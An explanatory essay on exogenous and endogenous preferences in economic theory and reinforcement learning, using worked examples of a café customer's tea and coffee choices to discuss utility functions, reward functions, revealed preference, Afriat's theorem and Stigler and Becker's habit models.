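# Exogenous preferences in economic and reinforcement-learning models

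## What does it mean for preferences to be exogenous?

In economics and reinforcement learning, preferences are exogenous when a model takes them as given and nothing in the model explains or changes them. A textbook economic model starts with a consumer who already ranks the goods on sale, and derives what that consumer buys at various prices. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, starts with a rule that already assigns the rewards. The opposite is endogenous preferences, which are determined within the model, so that a change in wages or schooling, for example, can alter what people want.

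*Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) traces the assumption that preferences are exogenous to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 asked his readers to imagine men who had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another. Bowles calls this a fiction, though he grants that it greatly simplifies economic theory. "Exogenous preferences" can mean several things, and people who argue about them are often defending or attacking different claims.

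### Where the model stops

A standard model of a national economy has two halves. One describes the market for goods, and it takes the interest rate as given and determines output. The other describes the market for money, and it takes income as given and determines the interest rate. So the interest rate is exogenous in the first half and endogenous in the second. Together, the two halves determine both output and the interest rate, while the money supply is still set outside the model. Whether the interest rate is exogenous therefore depends on what the model includes, not on anything about interest rates themselves.

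Whether preferences are exogenous also depends on the model. A model of one café's sales can take the customers' liking for tea as given, while a wider model could include the advertising or upbringing that produced it. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* models the whole economy and makes people's attitudes to risk depend on how much market risk they have met, so the extent of the market helps to form the tastes that people bring to it. Calling tastes exogenous therefore describes their role in a particular model and leaves open how people acquired them.

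Reinforcement learning also distinguishes between the agent (the learner that picks actions) and its environment (everything else). Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, assign anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* therefore counts a robot's motors and an animal's muscles as part of the environment. It also puts the computation of reward there, even though this presumably happens inside the animal's body, because that computation defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily.

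The boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in different places. In an exercise about driving, Sutton and Barto suggest that the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the accelerator, the torque on the tyres, or the choice of destination. Where the boundary is drawn has technical consequences. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a pre-processing step that one researcher counts as part of the agent and another as part of the environment. The problem is the same, but the optimal value function (the long-run reward to expect from each situation under the best behaviour) differs, and a single theoretical analysis can then give two different performance guarantees.

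Something can lie outside the agent and still be determined within the model. The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. The state of the world lies outside the agent, but it is endogenous because the agent's actions help determine it. The reward function is exogenous because an ordinary MDP contains no process that produces or revises it. The rewards the agent collects, however, are endogenous because they depend on what it does. Similarly, prices and income affect how much utility a consumer ends up with but do not change her utility function.

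### Tea, coffee and the machinery of choice

Suppose that Ana likes coffee better than tea, and tea better than water. Economists call an agent's ranking of the available options a preference relation. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) used a single symbol for this relation, $R$, where $x\,R\,y$ means that the chooser either prefers $x$ to $y$ or is indifferent between them. He required $R$ to satisfy two conditions.

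- Completeness: for all $x$ and $y$, either $x\,R\,y$ or $y\,R\,x$. Ana can compare any two drinks. (If both hold, she is indifferent.)
- Transitivity: if $x\,R\,y$ and $y\,R\,z$, then $x\,R\,z$. Since Ana ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, she must rank coffee above water.

Arrow also specified an order of events that already contains much of the idea of exogeneity. The chooser compares all possible pairs of options before she knows which options will be available. Once she knows, she takes the available option she ranks highest. If the café has run out of coffee, Ana orders tea, but her ranking stays the same.

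Both conditions are harder for people to meet than they seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who knows which of five objects she wants and so has no need to rank the other four. It also suggests that some people may be unable to say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Its case against transitivity uses a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may well be indifferent between each cup and the next. By transitivity she should then be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she clearly isn't.

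The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee might pay ten cents for each swap to a drink she prefers. After three swaps she has the drink she started with and is thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will keep paying no matter how much she has already spent, which is open to dispute.

A utility function assigns numbers to ranked options, with higher numbers for preferred ones, such as 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for water. If there are finitely many options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive, a standard theorem that appears in the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. With infinitely many options it may not exist, so economists usually add a continuity condition. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so 100,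 7 and −4 would fit Ana's ranking just as well, and neither set measures her pleasure.

The nearest thing in reinforcement learning is the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each step of an agent's interaction with its environment. Sutton and Barto write the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid S_{t-1}=s,\ A_{t-1}=a].$$

The agent tries to maximise the total reward over time, $R_{t+1}+R_{t+2}+\dots$, often with a discount on later rewards. Because it adds rewards together, their sizes matter as well as their order. Suppose an evening coffee gives Ana 3 and an evening tea gives her 2, but coffee keeps her awake and makes the next morning worth −2 instead of 0. Coffee totals 1 and tea totals 2, so she chooses tea. If the evening coffee were worth 10 instead of 3, coffee would total 8 and she would choose it. The four numbers would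 still be in the same order, so the change would be harmless for an economist's ordinal utility function, but here it reverses the decision.

The last term is policy, a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state. For example, a person might have a policy of drinking coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. Sutton and Barto call the policy the core of the agent in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, because it is enough by itself to determine behaviour. Learning changes the policy, mainly in response to reward. If an action leads to low reward, the agent may try another one in that situation next time.

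Everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish policy from reward. "Ana prefers tea in the evening" could describe either one. With the original numbers, it is true only of her policy, because she orders tea in the evening even though coffee brings a higher immediate reward. Similarly, a program that switches from coffee to tea halfway through training has usually learned a new policy under the same reward function. In the ordinary set-up, its behaviour is endogenous but its goal is exogenous.

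### Four claims that often travel together

Someone who hears that Ana's preferences are exogenous might take it to mean any of these:

- The model does not explain why she has them.
- They are stable, that is, they stay the same over the period studied.
- Nothing that happens inside the model alters them.
- They are the right standard for judging how well off she is.

Strictly speaking, preferences are exogenous when the model does not explain them and nothing inside the model influences them. Whether they stay stable over time is a separate question. The claim about welfare is a value judgement, which a model's structure cannot establish.

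Writers who call preferences exogenous often make several claims at once. In a passage from his later work on social choice, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Arrow took individual values "as data" and also assumed that the social decision process could not alter them. He called this the standard view in economic theory but acknowledged that Veblen, J. M. Clark and Knight had thought it unrealistic.

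Preferences can be exogenous without being stable. Suppose Ana's utility from hot tea is $2+\theta_t$ and her utility from iced coffee is 3, where $\theta_t$ is 2 in January and 0 in July. Economists call a term like $\theta_t$ a taste shock. Ana chooses tea in January (4 against 3) and iced coffee in July (3 against 2). Her tastes change with the seasons, but they are still exogenous because $\theta_t$ depends on the time of year and not on anything Ana or the café does.

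Suppose a developer wants a program to recommend drinks. She asks a few thousand people which of two drinks they prefer, fits a reward function to their answers (a step called reward learning), and then trains a policy against the fixed function. Although the function came from data, it is exogenous in a model of the training stage because the policy cannot change it, but it is endogenous in a model of the whole project, where it is an output. If the developer kept updating the function with new answers while the recommendations were shaping what people liked, the policy could influence the function even during the training stage.

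Habit makes it harder to say whether preferences are exogenous. Suppose Ana gets a utility of 2 from tea and $1+h$ from coffee, where $h$ is the number of coffees she has drunk in the past three days. If she has had no coffee in that time, she picks tea. If the office machine then serves only coffee for three days and she drinks one cup a day, she arrives at the café with $h=3$ and picks coffee, which now has a utility of 4. Her ranking of the two drinks has changed because of what she drank, even though the utility formula has stayed the same.

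The function that ranks combinations of drinks and drinking histories is stable, but her ranking of tea against coffee on a given morning isn't. In the encyclopedia entry *Endogenous Preferences*, Zizzo accepts that an economist can always fit apparently unstable tastes into a stable function by adding suitable assumptions, but he doubts that such ad hoc additions are serious rivals to a psychologically realistic account of change. Either way, a dispute over whether tastes are fixed can't be resolved until both sides say which of the two rankings they mean.

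A change in behaviour is poor evidence for a change in preferences. If the café doubles the price of coffee and Ana buys tea, the price explains her choice, and her ranking of the two drinks may not have changed. To distinguish the two cases, Bowles proposes checking whether the new preferences also explain behaviour in situations unlike the one that produced them, as they should if an institution has really changed them. If Ana now also asks for tea at a friend's house, where both drinks are free, the evidence for a changed preference is much stronger. It is still not conclusive, since she may only have learned that tea is nicer than she had believed.

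Satisfying a person's preference ranking can harm her even if the ranking is unexplained, stable and immune to influence, for instance if it rests on a false belief about what she is drinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry distinguishes three views of welfare, which define it in terms of material conditions, the satisfaction of wishes, or mental states such as happiness. Only the view based on wishes refers to preferences in the ordinary sense, and its defenders usually want to filter or correct the wishes first. People's choices also reflect their concern for others and their ideas of justice, so a ranking that predicts what someone chooses will probably include too much to measure how well her own life is going.

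A reward function can be exogenous and never change, yet still be a bad measure of what its designer wants. For example, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking its opponent's pieces, because it might learn to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game.

Welfare judgements, however, rely on the assumption that nothing inside the model alters preferences. Arrow observed that if the method of making social choices can itself affect people's values, it becomes much harder to know what it means for one method to be preferable to another. Zizzo makes the same point about policy. A policy that changes the utility function also changes the standard for judging that policy. His partial remedy is to look for policies that are better, or worse, by both the preferences people held beforehand and those they hold afterwards. For many policies, the two sets of preferences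 will presumably give different results.

### Two confusions

Whether preferences are exogenous is independent of whether they are selfish, though critics of economics sometimes treat the two as one assumption. Arrow let each individual order whole states of society "by whatever standards he deems relevant", and his examples include a believer in equality who ranks societies by how evenly they distribute income. He distinguished tastes, which concern a person's own consumption, from values, which add her standards of fairness. He observed that markets respond only to tastes, but he took both as given. Bowles, who treats preferences as endogenous, defines them just as broadly, including moral commitments, habits and even addictions. On his account, selfishness can itself be endogenous, because economic institutions may induce self-regarding behaviour that then becomes part of a person's repertoire.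 Reward functions are also unrestricted in content. For example, Sutton and Barto describe a robot that is rewarded for collecting other people's empty soda cans.

A modeller can assume fixed tastes while knowing that people change, just as an economist can hold the interest rate constant in a model of the goods market while knowing that it moves. A study of a café's prices can reasonably treat customers' liking for tea as given over a week, but not over thirty years. The modeller assumes that whatever forms tastes either works too slowly to matter in the period or is unconnected with the thing under study. Bowles objects to cases where this assumption fails because the institution or policy being studied itself helps form tastes. He argues that an economist who leaves out that effect can neither predict the policy's consequences accurately nor evaluate them coherently.

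## What is left for an economic model to explain once tastes are fixed?

With tastes fixed, an economic model can still explain how people respond to changes in their circumstances. The economist varies prices, incomes, technology and laws, and works out which available option each person ranks highest under each combination. Any difference in behaviour must then come from a difference in circumstances. Economists have defended this approach since at least the 1890s, though for quite different reasons.

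### Given ends and scarce means

*An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932) gave the doctrine its best-known form. Most English-speaking economists then defined economics as the study of the causes of material welfare, and Robbins thought this misdescribed their work. Their theory of wages covered orchestral players as well as sewage collectors, although an orchestra adds nothing to anyone's material welfare. Robinson Crusoe's chats with his parrot were not "economic" in the old sense, but if he came home and talked to the parrot on stage for a living, the performances would have an economic side.

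All these cases involve scarcity. People want several things but lack the time or means to get them all, and they can put the same time and means to different uses, so they have to choose. Economics therefore studies behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins’s Essay on the Nature and Significance*, says this is still the most widely used definition of the subject.

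Robbins's definition of economics leaves the choice of ends to other disciplines. He imagined a community of pleasure-seekers who become ascetics after a visit from a preacher like Savonarola, the friar who denounced luxury in fifteenth-century Florence. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can explain both changes with existing theory by treating the conversion only as a change in demand, but she does not try to explain why the preaching worked.

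Robbins did not think that tastes were stable. He mocked the idea that a hypothetical economist could measure the demand for herrings in 1907–08, find that a 1% rise in price cut purchases by 1.3%, and treat the figure as a law. Fashion, cookery, the supply of other foods and even a change in theological views could all alter it. He thought the causes of people's valuations were too varied to follow any law, and that economists could not predict how valuations would change. His main evidence was that historical and institutional economists had looked for lasting quantitative laws for a hundred years without finding one. That record is a reason to doubt that a universal law of taste exists, but a much weaker reason to ignore a particular influence whose effect someone could measure, such as an advertising campaign.

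Robbins also used the words "endogenous" and "exogenous", a distinction he took from Austrian economists. If a government prints money and the currency then loses value abroad, the fall is endogenous, since it follows from a given demand for money. If the currency falls first and the government responds by printing money, he called the printing exogenous because a new human decision had interrupted the chain of causes, though he knew the fall had provoked that decision. He wanted economists to consider such reactions when they gave practical advice, but to keep them separate from economic laws. Treating tastes the same way would put a taste that responds to prices outside economics, even though it depends on things economists study.

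Other economists gave a more practical reason. Irving Fisher wrote in 1892 that building a theory of psychology was not the economist's job (quoted in McFadden 2013, *The New Science of Pleasure*). Milton Friedman later called the practice of taking tastes as given "primarily a case of division of labor" (quoted in Jacobs 2016, *Accounting for Changing Tastes*). On this view, psychologists study how people form wants, and economists study the consequences of those wants. Bowles's objection applies when the wages or markets that economists study change what people want.

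Producers have to anticipate what consumers will want over long periods of production, and Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that this implies some stability in those wants. A coffee grower who plants trees today is betting on people's tastes several years from now. The argument supports approximate stability, at least for goods that take a long time to make, but it doesn't settle whether those tastes respond to what producers do.

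### Solving the consumer's problem

Paul Samuelson did more than anyone to turn this programme into mathematics. The introduction to *Interview with Paul Samuelson* describes his method as reducing an economic problem to a few simple relations and then, if possible, rewriting it as constrained optimisation, or finding the best option within some limit. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this with physics. Although nobody supposes that Galileo's ball is trying to minimise anything, physicists describe it as rolling down a slope as if to minimise a certain quantity because this helps them make predictions.

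Here is the consumer's version. Ana, the café customer from the earlier examples, has an income of $m$ dollars a month. She buys $x$ cups of coffee at price $p$ and spends the other $y$ dollars on everything else. Suppose her utility function is

$$u = x^a y^{1-a},$$

where $a$, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of her taste for coffee. Her limit is the budget $px + y = m$.

At the best affordable combination, the last dollar spent on coffee must add as much utility as the last dollar spent on other things, since otherwise she could gain by moving a dollar across. McFadden traces this rule to Jules Dupuit (1844) and Hermann Gossen (1854). A little more coffee adds utility at the rate $au/x$ per cup, or $au/(px)$ per dollar, and other spending adds it at the rate $(1-a)u/y$ per dollar. Setting the two equal gives $ay = (1-a)px$. Replacing $y$ with $m - px$ then gives $px = am$,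 so

$$x = \frac{am}{p}.$$

Ana spends a fixed 30% of her income on coffee. On an income of 100 dollars a month, that is 30 dollars. She buys 15 cups when coffee costs 2 dollars and 10 cups when it costs 3. Only the price has changed, so it explains the whole drop in the number of cups she buys.

Economists call this kind of comparison comparative statics. They solve the problem, change one of the givens, solve it again and compare the two answers, without describing how Ana gets from one to the other. Robbins called the same procedure the "Theory of Variations" and used the removal of a tax as one of his examples.

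Now suppose that Ana's taste for coffee weakens as well, and $a$ falls from 0.3 to 0.24 when the price goes up. She buys $0.24 \times 100/3 = 8$ cups. If $a$ depends on $p$ and income stays the same, differentiating the demand formula gives

$$\frac{dx}{dp} = -\frac{am}{p^2} + \frac{m}{p}\,\frac{da}{dp}.$$

The term $-am/p^2$ is the effect of the price on a person whose taste stays the same. The term containing $da/dp$ is the effect through her taste, which is zero in the standard model. McFadden states the assumption behind this in general form, writing utility as $U(x,z,r)$, where $x$ is now the whole basket of goods, $z$ covers factors such as experience and social surroundings, and $r$ stands for the personal characteristics that shape tastes. His "fundamental consumer sovereignty assumption" is that $r$ does not depend on the person's opportunities or choices. Prices are part of her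 opportunities, so for Ana this means $da/dp = 0$. The assumption still allows $a$ to change for an unrelated reason, such as the weather.

The fall from 15 cups to 8 can't be split uniquely between price and taste, even by someone who knows exactly how both changed. If the price changes first, it accounts for a drop of 5 (from 15 to 10) and taste for a drop of 2. If taste changes first, it accounts for a drop of 3 (from 15 to 12) and the price for a drop of 4. An economist who assumes that $da/dp$ is zero will attribute all 7 cups to the price.

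### Different tastes, same purchases

That economist need not get the numbers wrong, because a different utility function, fixed throughout, fits both of Ana's purchases. Take

$$u = y + \frac{29x - x^2/2}{7}.$$

Another cup is now worth $(29-x)/7$ dollars to her, and she buys coffee until this equals the price, so $x = 29 - 7p$. She buys 15 cups at 2 dollars and 8 at 3 dollars, with no change in her tastes.

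Those two observations alone can't show whether Ana's taste had changed, but the explanations make different predictions about other situations. The table shows her monthly cups of coffee under the original model, under a model in which the share falls steadily as the price rises ($a = 0.42 - 0.06p$), and under the new fixed utility function.

| | Price 2 | Price 3 | Price 4 | Price 2, income 200 |
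|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share fixed at 0.3 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Share falls with price | 15 | 8 | 4.5 | 30 |
| New fixed utility function | 15 | 8 | 1 | 15 |

A third price, or a rise in Ana's income, would rule out at least one of the two remaining explanations, but it wouldn't settle whether tastes are fixed. If her share responds to the price immediately, and recovers just as quickly when the price comes down, another fixed utility function yields the middle row exactly. (Its expenditure function is $u\,p^{0.42}e^{-0.06p}$, and differentiating that with respect to $p$ gives the demand in the middle row for any price below 7.) Economists have good methods, which McFadden reviews, for recovering preferences from a demand function that meets the conditions for utility maximisation. These methods recover a fixed utility function because they assume that there is one.

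A lasting change of taste is easier to detect. Suppose the price goes back to 2 dollars and Ana's income is still 100. If her taste never changed, she should buy 15 cups again, but if $a$ has stayed at 0.24, she will buy 12. To explain 12 cups with fixed tastes, an economist would have to say that she is indifferent between buying 12 and buying 15, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

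### Does fixing tastes keep economists honest?

The usual argument for fixed tastes is that they rule out lazy explanations. Khalil, in the encyclopedia entry *Tastes*, gives the example of someone who suddenly buys more oranges than usual. Saying "She started to like oranges more" would fit the observation but explain nothing. If tastes are fixed, the explanation has to be something else, such as a lower price, a rise in the price of other fruit or new information about health. Similarly, Khalil prefers to explain the declining stigma on living together outside marriage by the contraceptive pill, the welfare state and women's paid work, rather than by saying that Europeans and North Americans became more humane. He calls explanations by taste an "intellectual retreat", following George Stigler and Gary Becker, who tried to explain many apparent changes in taste with fixed preferences.

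Ana's case shows that the worry is real. If an economist may pick a new value of $a$ every month, he can set it equal to the share of her income that she spent on coffee that month. His model will then fit any record of her purchases, so it can't predict what she will buy. According to Jacobs, Robert Michael and Becker argued in 1973 that no social science had a well-developed theory of how people form preferences, so giving up the assumption of stable preferences would lead to this kind of empty explanation.

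Jacobs replies that fixed preferences can be equally empty, for much the reason Zizzo gave, because an economist can always add another factor to the utility function, even one that nobody can observe. I think the table supports Jacobs. The model in which Ana's share falls with the price predicts that she will buy 4.5 cups at 4 dollars, and she could prove it wrong by buying 6. A definite rule makes a model risky, and a model can have a definite rule for how tastes change.

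Khalil's example about marriage has a further weakness. Researchers can date and measure the pill and women's wages, but these could have both reduced the drawbacks of living together and changed what people thought of it, so finding the first effect does not rule out the second. Khalil recommends only that economists assume, as a first approximation, that tastes are similar across people and cultures. He thinks economics would do better not to assume that one person's tastes stay fixed over time.

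In *The Instability of Preferences*, Bronk and Beckert (2022) criticize economists for treating preferences as one more part of a model's parameter specification. They quote Kenneth Boulding's 1969 joke about the "Immaculate Conception of the Indifference Curve". (An indifference curve joins combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally.) They also object that if a preference is by definition whatever a choice reveals, it cannot explain the choice. "Ana bought coffee because she preferred it" would then only mean that she bought coffee. This objection is right about a single purchase, but with several purchases at different prices, the assumption of one unchanging ranking rules out some combinations of choices.

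### Choices that no fixed taste can explain

In a 1938 article Samuelson complained that even the most modern work on demand still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from purchases instead. Wong quotes his claim that three postulates were enough to found the theory of consumer behaviour. The famous one is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a shopper who buys basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B reveals a preference for A, and she should never buy B when she could afford A.

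Here is a shopper who breaks the rule. She buys only tea and coffee, and each pair of numbers gives tea first.

- At prices (1, 2) she buys (1, 2), one tea and two coffees, for 5 dollars. The basket (2, 1) would have cost her 4.
- At prices (2, 1) she buys (2, 1), two teas and one coffee, also for 5 dollars. The basket (1, 2) would have cost her 4.

Each time, she turned down the other basket although it was a dollar cheaper. To get a contradiction, we also need to assume that she is non-satiated, meaning that however much she has, some slightly different basket would please her more. At prices (1, 2), she could have used the dollar she would have saved to buy something a little better than (2, 1), so she must rank (1, 2) strictly above (2, 1). By the same reasoning, her other purchase puts (2, 1) strictly above (1, 2), and no single utility function can produce both rankings. Without non-satiation,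 any purchases would be consistent with some utility function, since somebody who is indifferent between all baskets can buy anything.

A change of taste easily explains her purchases. In the utility function used for Ana, with $x$ now standing for tea, let $a$ be 0.2 on the first occasion and 0.8 on the second. She then spends 1 of her 5 dollars on tea the first time and 4 the second, as observed.

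For longer records, economists use a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Write $p^t$ for the prices on occasion $t$ and $x^t$ for the basket bought then. Some non-satiated utility function fits all the observations if and only if there are numbers $U_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of occasions $s$ and $t$,

$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p^t\!\cdot(x^s - x^t).$$

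Roughly, $U_t$ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is what an extra dollar was worth at the time. The expression $p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)$ is how much more the other basket would have cost. For the tea and coffee shopper it is −1 on both occasions, so we need $U_2 \le U_1 - \lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding these gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible because $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive.

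Ana's choices pass the test. At the old price of 2 dollars a cup, she bought 15 cups and 70 dollars of other things, a basket that would cost 115 dollars at the new price of 3 dollars. At the new price, she bought 8 cups and 76 dollars of other things, which would have cost 92 dollars at the old price. With both $\lambda$s equal to 1, the conditions only require the old basket to have between 8 and 15 more units of utility than the new one, so a difference of 10 satisfies them. The theorem is a much fairer test of fixed tastes than the formula $x = am/p$ because it doesn't require guessing the form of the utility function.

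Ana could hardly have contradicted her earlier choice, because when one price rises and income stays the same, everything she can now afford was affordable before, and her old basket no longer is. Even buying 25 cups at 3 dollars would have been consistent with it. A contradiction requires two budgets that cross, so that on each occasion the shopper can afford the basket she buys on the other.

Jacobs reports that studies of consumption over time, by Koo in 1963 and Landsburg in 1981, rarely found violations of consistency. But incomes in such data mostly rise steadily, so budgets seldom cross and violations had few opportunities to appear. Laboratory experiments can present people with budgets that do cross, and Sippel found substantial rates of violation in one published in 1997. I would put more weight on the experiments, at least as evidence that people are not exactly consistent.

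A violation doesn't necessarily mean that tastes have changed, though, because these tests examine stability and rationality together, as Jacobs points out. Our shopper's tastes may have changed, or they may have stayed constant while she chose carelessly. She may also have taken a high price as a sign of quality, since she bought more of the more expensive drink each time. Even if her tastes did change, we can't tell from her purchases alone whether the prices contributed to the change. Passing the test is also inconclusive, because people can be consistent by luck.

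### Predicting choices and judging outcomes

According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson's aim in 1938 was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better or worse off. At 2 dollars a cup, for example, Ana could have bought 8 cups and 76 dollars of other things and had 8 dollars left over, but she chose 15 cups and 70 dollars of other things. If her ranking is the same in both months, an economist can conclude without a formula for her utility that the higher price has made her worse off.

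Preferences are used here both to predict what Ana will buy and to judge how she has fared. The second use is usually called consumer sovereignty. Frank Taussig wrote in 1912, in a passage that McFadden quotes, that "we must accept the consumer as the final judge", even though people sometimes buy foolish or harmful things. This is a moral position, and many people find it attractive because the alternative seems to be that officials decide what is good for everyone else. But the difficulty that Arrow and Zizzo raised applies once people's circumstances shape their tastes. Khalil imagines a monopolist who has taught consumers to like a product more in the monopolist's own container. Breaking up the monopoly lowers the price but also removes the container, so an economist who judges by the consumers' current tastes may find no benefit.

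Robbins wanted to keep the two jobs apart. He denied that we could compare one person's satisfaction with another's by observation, so he thought economic science could not show that moving money from rich to poor would increase total satisfaction. He also refused to treat a market outcome as good just because it satisfied demand. "Equilibrium is just equilibrium", he wrote. In his view, a tariff on wheat that makes consumers poorer is not uneconomical if it is meant to secure food in wartime and does so without waste.

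Economists who wanted to judge policies without comparing people's satisfactions have mostly relied on a criterion named after Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if, by each person's own ranking, it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A situation is Pareto efficient if no such improvement is possible. Suppose Ana has a tea but prefers coffee, and Ben has a coffee but prefers tea. Swapping is a Pareto improvement regardless of which of them gains more, and the resulting allocation is efficient.

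The Pareto criterion needs one ranking per person. Suppose a ban on night-time deliveries lets Ana's neighbours sleep but raises the price of coffee from 2 dollars to 3, and the neighbours are still better off after paying her 12.50 dollars a month in compensation. Her taste for coffee, $a$, also falls from 0.3 to 0.24. She goes from buying 15 cups and 70 dollars of other things to buying 9 cups and 85.50 dollars of other things. With $a = 0.3$, her utility drops from 44.1 to 43.5, so the ban is not a Pareto improvement. With $a = 0.24$, her utility rises from 48.4 to 49.8, so the ban is a Pareto improvement if nobody else loses. Her purchases are the same in both calculations, and the criterion gives no basis for choosing between her two rankings.

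## Can fixed preferences account for tastes that seem to change?

Fixed preferences can usually account for tastes that seem to change if the economist lets utility depend on a person's past as well as on what she consumes today, as the formula for Ana's coffee habit did. The general technique is state augmentation, or adding past experience to the state variables.

In place of a utility function that differs from date to date, the economist writes

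$$u(x_t, S_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = f(S_t, x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is what the person consumes at date $t$, and $S_t$ is a summary of her past. The functions $u$ and $f$ stay the same. Her ranking of the available options can still change, because what she consumes today alters tomorrow's $S$.

### Learning to like music

Stigler and Becker (1977) defended a strong version of this approach in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They took the title, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that people don't argue over tastes for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains: both "will be there next year, too", and are the same for everyone. The title is more often read as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste. Their claim is much stronger than exogeneity because it also makes tastes stable over time and similar across people. Stigler and Becker did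 not think they could prove it, and asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations were.

Stigler and Becker discuss a case from Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. In their account, people combine the goods they buy with their own time and skill to produce "commodities", such as music appreciation, and get utility from these rather than directly from the goods. Music appreciation has no market price because nobody sells it, but producing it has a cost, which economists call its shadow price.

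The household's utility function, $U(M, Z)$, never changes. $M$ is music appreciation and $Z$ is everything else the household produces. The amount of $M$ depends on the hours spent listening and on skill, or "music capital", which grows with past listening and education. Suppose an hour of Ana's time is worth 20 dollars, and as a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from it. After a year of concerts she gets two units, so the shadow price of each unit has fallen from 20 dollars to 10. She consumes more appreciation because its price has fallen, just as she would buy more coffee at half the price.

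Stigler and Becker's full formula for the shadow price is

$$\pi_M = \frac{w}{MP} - A,$$

where $w$ is the value of an hour, $MP$ is the extra appreciation an hour produces, and $A$ is the value of the time that today's listening will save later on. Young people have many years in which to use their skill, so $A$ gives them a reason to listen even before they get much out of it. It shrinks towards zero at the end of life.

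Cheaper appreciation does not necessarily mean more hours of listening, since a skilled listener needs less time for each unit. If we leave out $A$ and assume that demand for appreciation is proportional to $\pi_M^{-\varepsilon}$, a 1% rise in the price cuts demand by about $\varepsilon$%. When an hour yields $s$ units, the price is $w/s$ and the hours needed are $M/s$, which is proportional to $s^{\varepsilon-1}$, so hours rise with skill only if $\varepsilon > 1$. Doubling Ana's skill doubles her hours if $\varepsilon = 2$ but cuts them by 29% if $\varepsilon = 0.5$, although she then consumes 41% more appreciation.

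Stigler and Becker apply the same algebra to heroin, which they treat as an input to "euphoria". Past use destroys capital, so each dose produces less euphoria. If the yield halves and the price elasticity of demand for euphoria is $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the user gets 29% less euphoria and takes 41% more heroin. They conclude that insensitivity to price causes heroin addiction, the reverse of what most people think. If so, a tax or a crackdown on dealers would do little to reduce addicts' use and would mainly make them poorer.

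### Advertising and fashion

John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the central function of advertising is to create desires that did not exist before. Stigler and Becker answered that advertising changes prices instead. In their example, a woman who buys a necklace wants social prestige, and the amount she gets depends partly on what she believes about the necklace. If $x$ is the quantity of the product and $A$ now stands for advertising, she gets $g(A)\,x$ units of prestige, at a shadow price of $p/g(A)$ each. Suppose a 300-dollar necklace seems to confer 100 units of prestige before a campaign and 150 afterwards. The shadow price of prestige falls from 3 dollars a unit to 2, so she buys more of it, although her desire for prestige hasn't changed.

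They insisted that this was more than a change of language. In the usual theory, a firm under perfect competition has no reason to advertise, but in theirs it may have a strong one. If many other products confer prestige, the firm can supply more prestige without driving down its price. They acknowledged in a footnote that this result can fail if tougher competition also makes it harder for a firm to set its product apart.

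The weak point is $g$, which covers false beliefs as well as true ones. Stigler and Becker themselves said that information is extremely difficult to measure directly. A campaign that made people believe the necklace conferred more prestige could produce the same sales as one that made them want the necklace more, so a researcher could not distinguish Stigler and Becker's explanation from Galbraith's using sales figures alone.

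Stigler and Becker explain fashion using things that are easier to observe. People want social distinction, which depends on their own efforts and on what the people around them do. When the neighbours buy this year's coats, last year's coat confers less distinction, and its owner has to spend more to keep up. They predicted that a rise in everybody's income would increase a person's spending on fashion by more than a rise in her income alone. Researchers could test this without measuring anyone's beliefs.

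### A habit in numbers

Some habits can be explained without a special utility function. Stigler and Becker pointed out that finding the best price takes effort, so it makes sense to find a good shop and keep going back. If a search costs $C$, the best price found is $p$, and the price at the chosen shop rises by a fraction $\delta$ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is roughly $\sqrt{2C/(\delta p)}$. With a search cost of 6 dollars, a price of 3 dollars and a 1% rise per purchase, that is 20 purchases. Someone who buys coffee at the same café 20 times in a row may just be avoiding the effort of another search.

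Other habits seem to work through enjoyment itself. Suppose Ana spends 10 dollars a week on coffee, $c$, and other goods, $y$, and each costs 1 dollar a unit. Her utility is

$$u = \tfrac12\log(c-g) + \tfrac12\log y,$$

where $g$ is half the coffee she drank the week before. She needs $g$ cups just to feel normal, and only the coffee beyond that gives her any utility. She therefore buys $g$ cups and splits the remaining $10-g$ dollars equally between more coffee and other goods. This gives

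$$c = g + \frac{10-g}{2} = 5 + \frac{g}{2} = 5 + 0.25\,c_{\text{last week}}.$$

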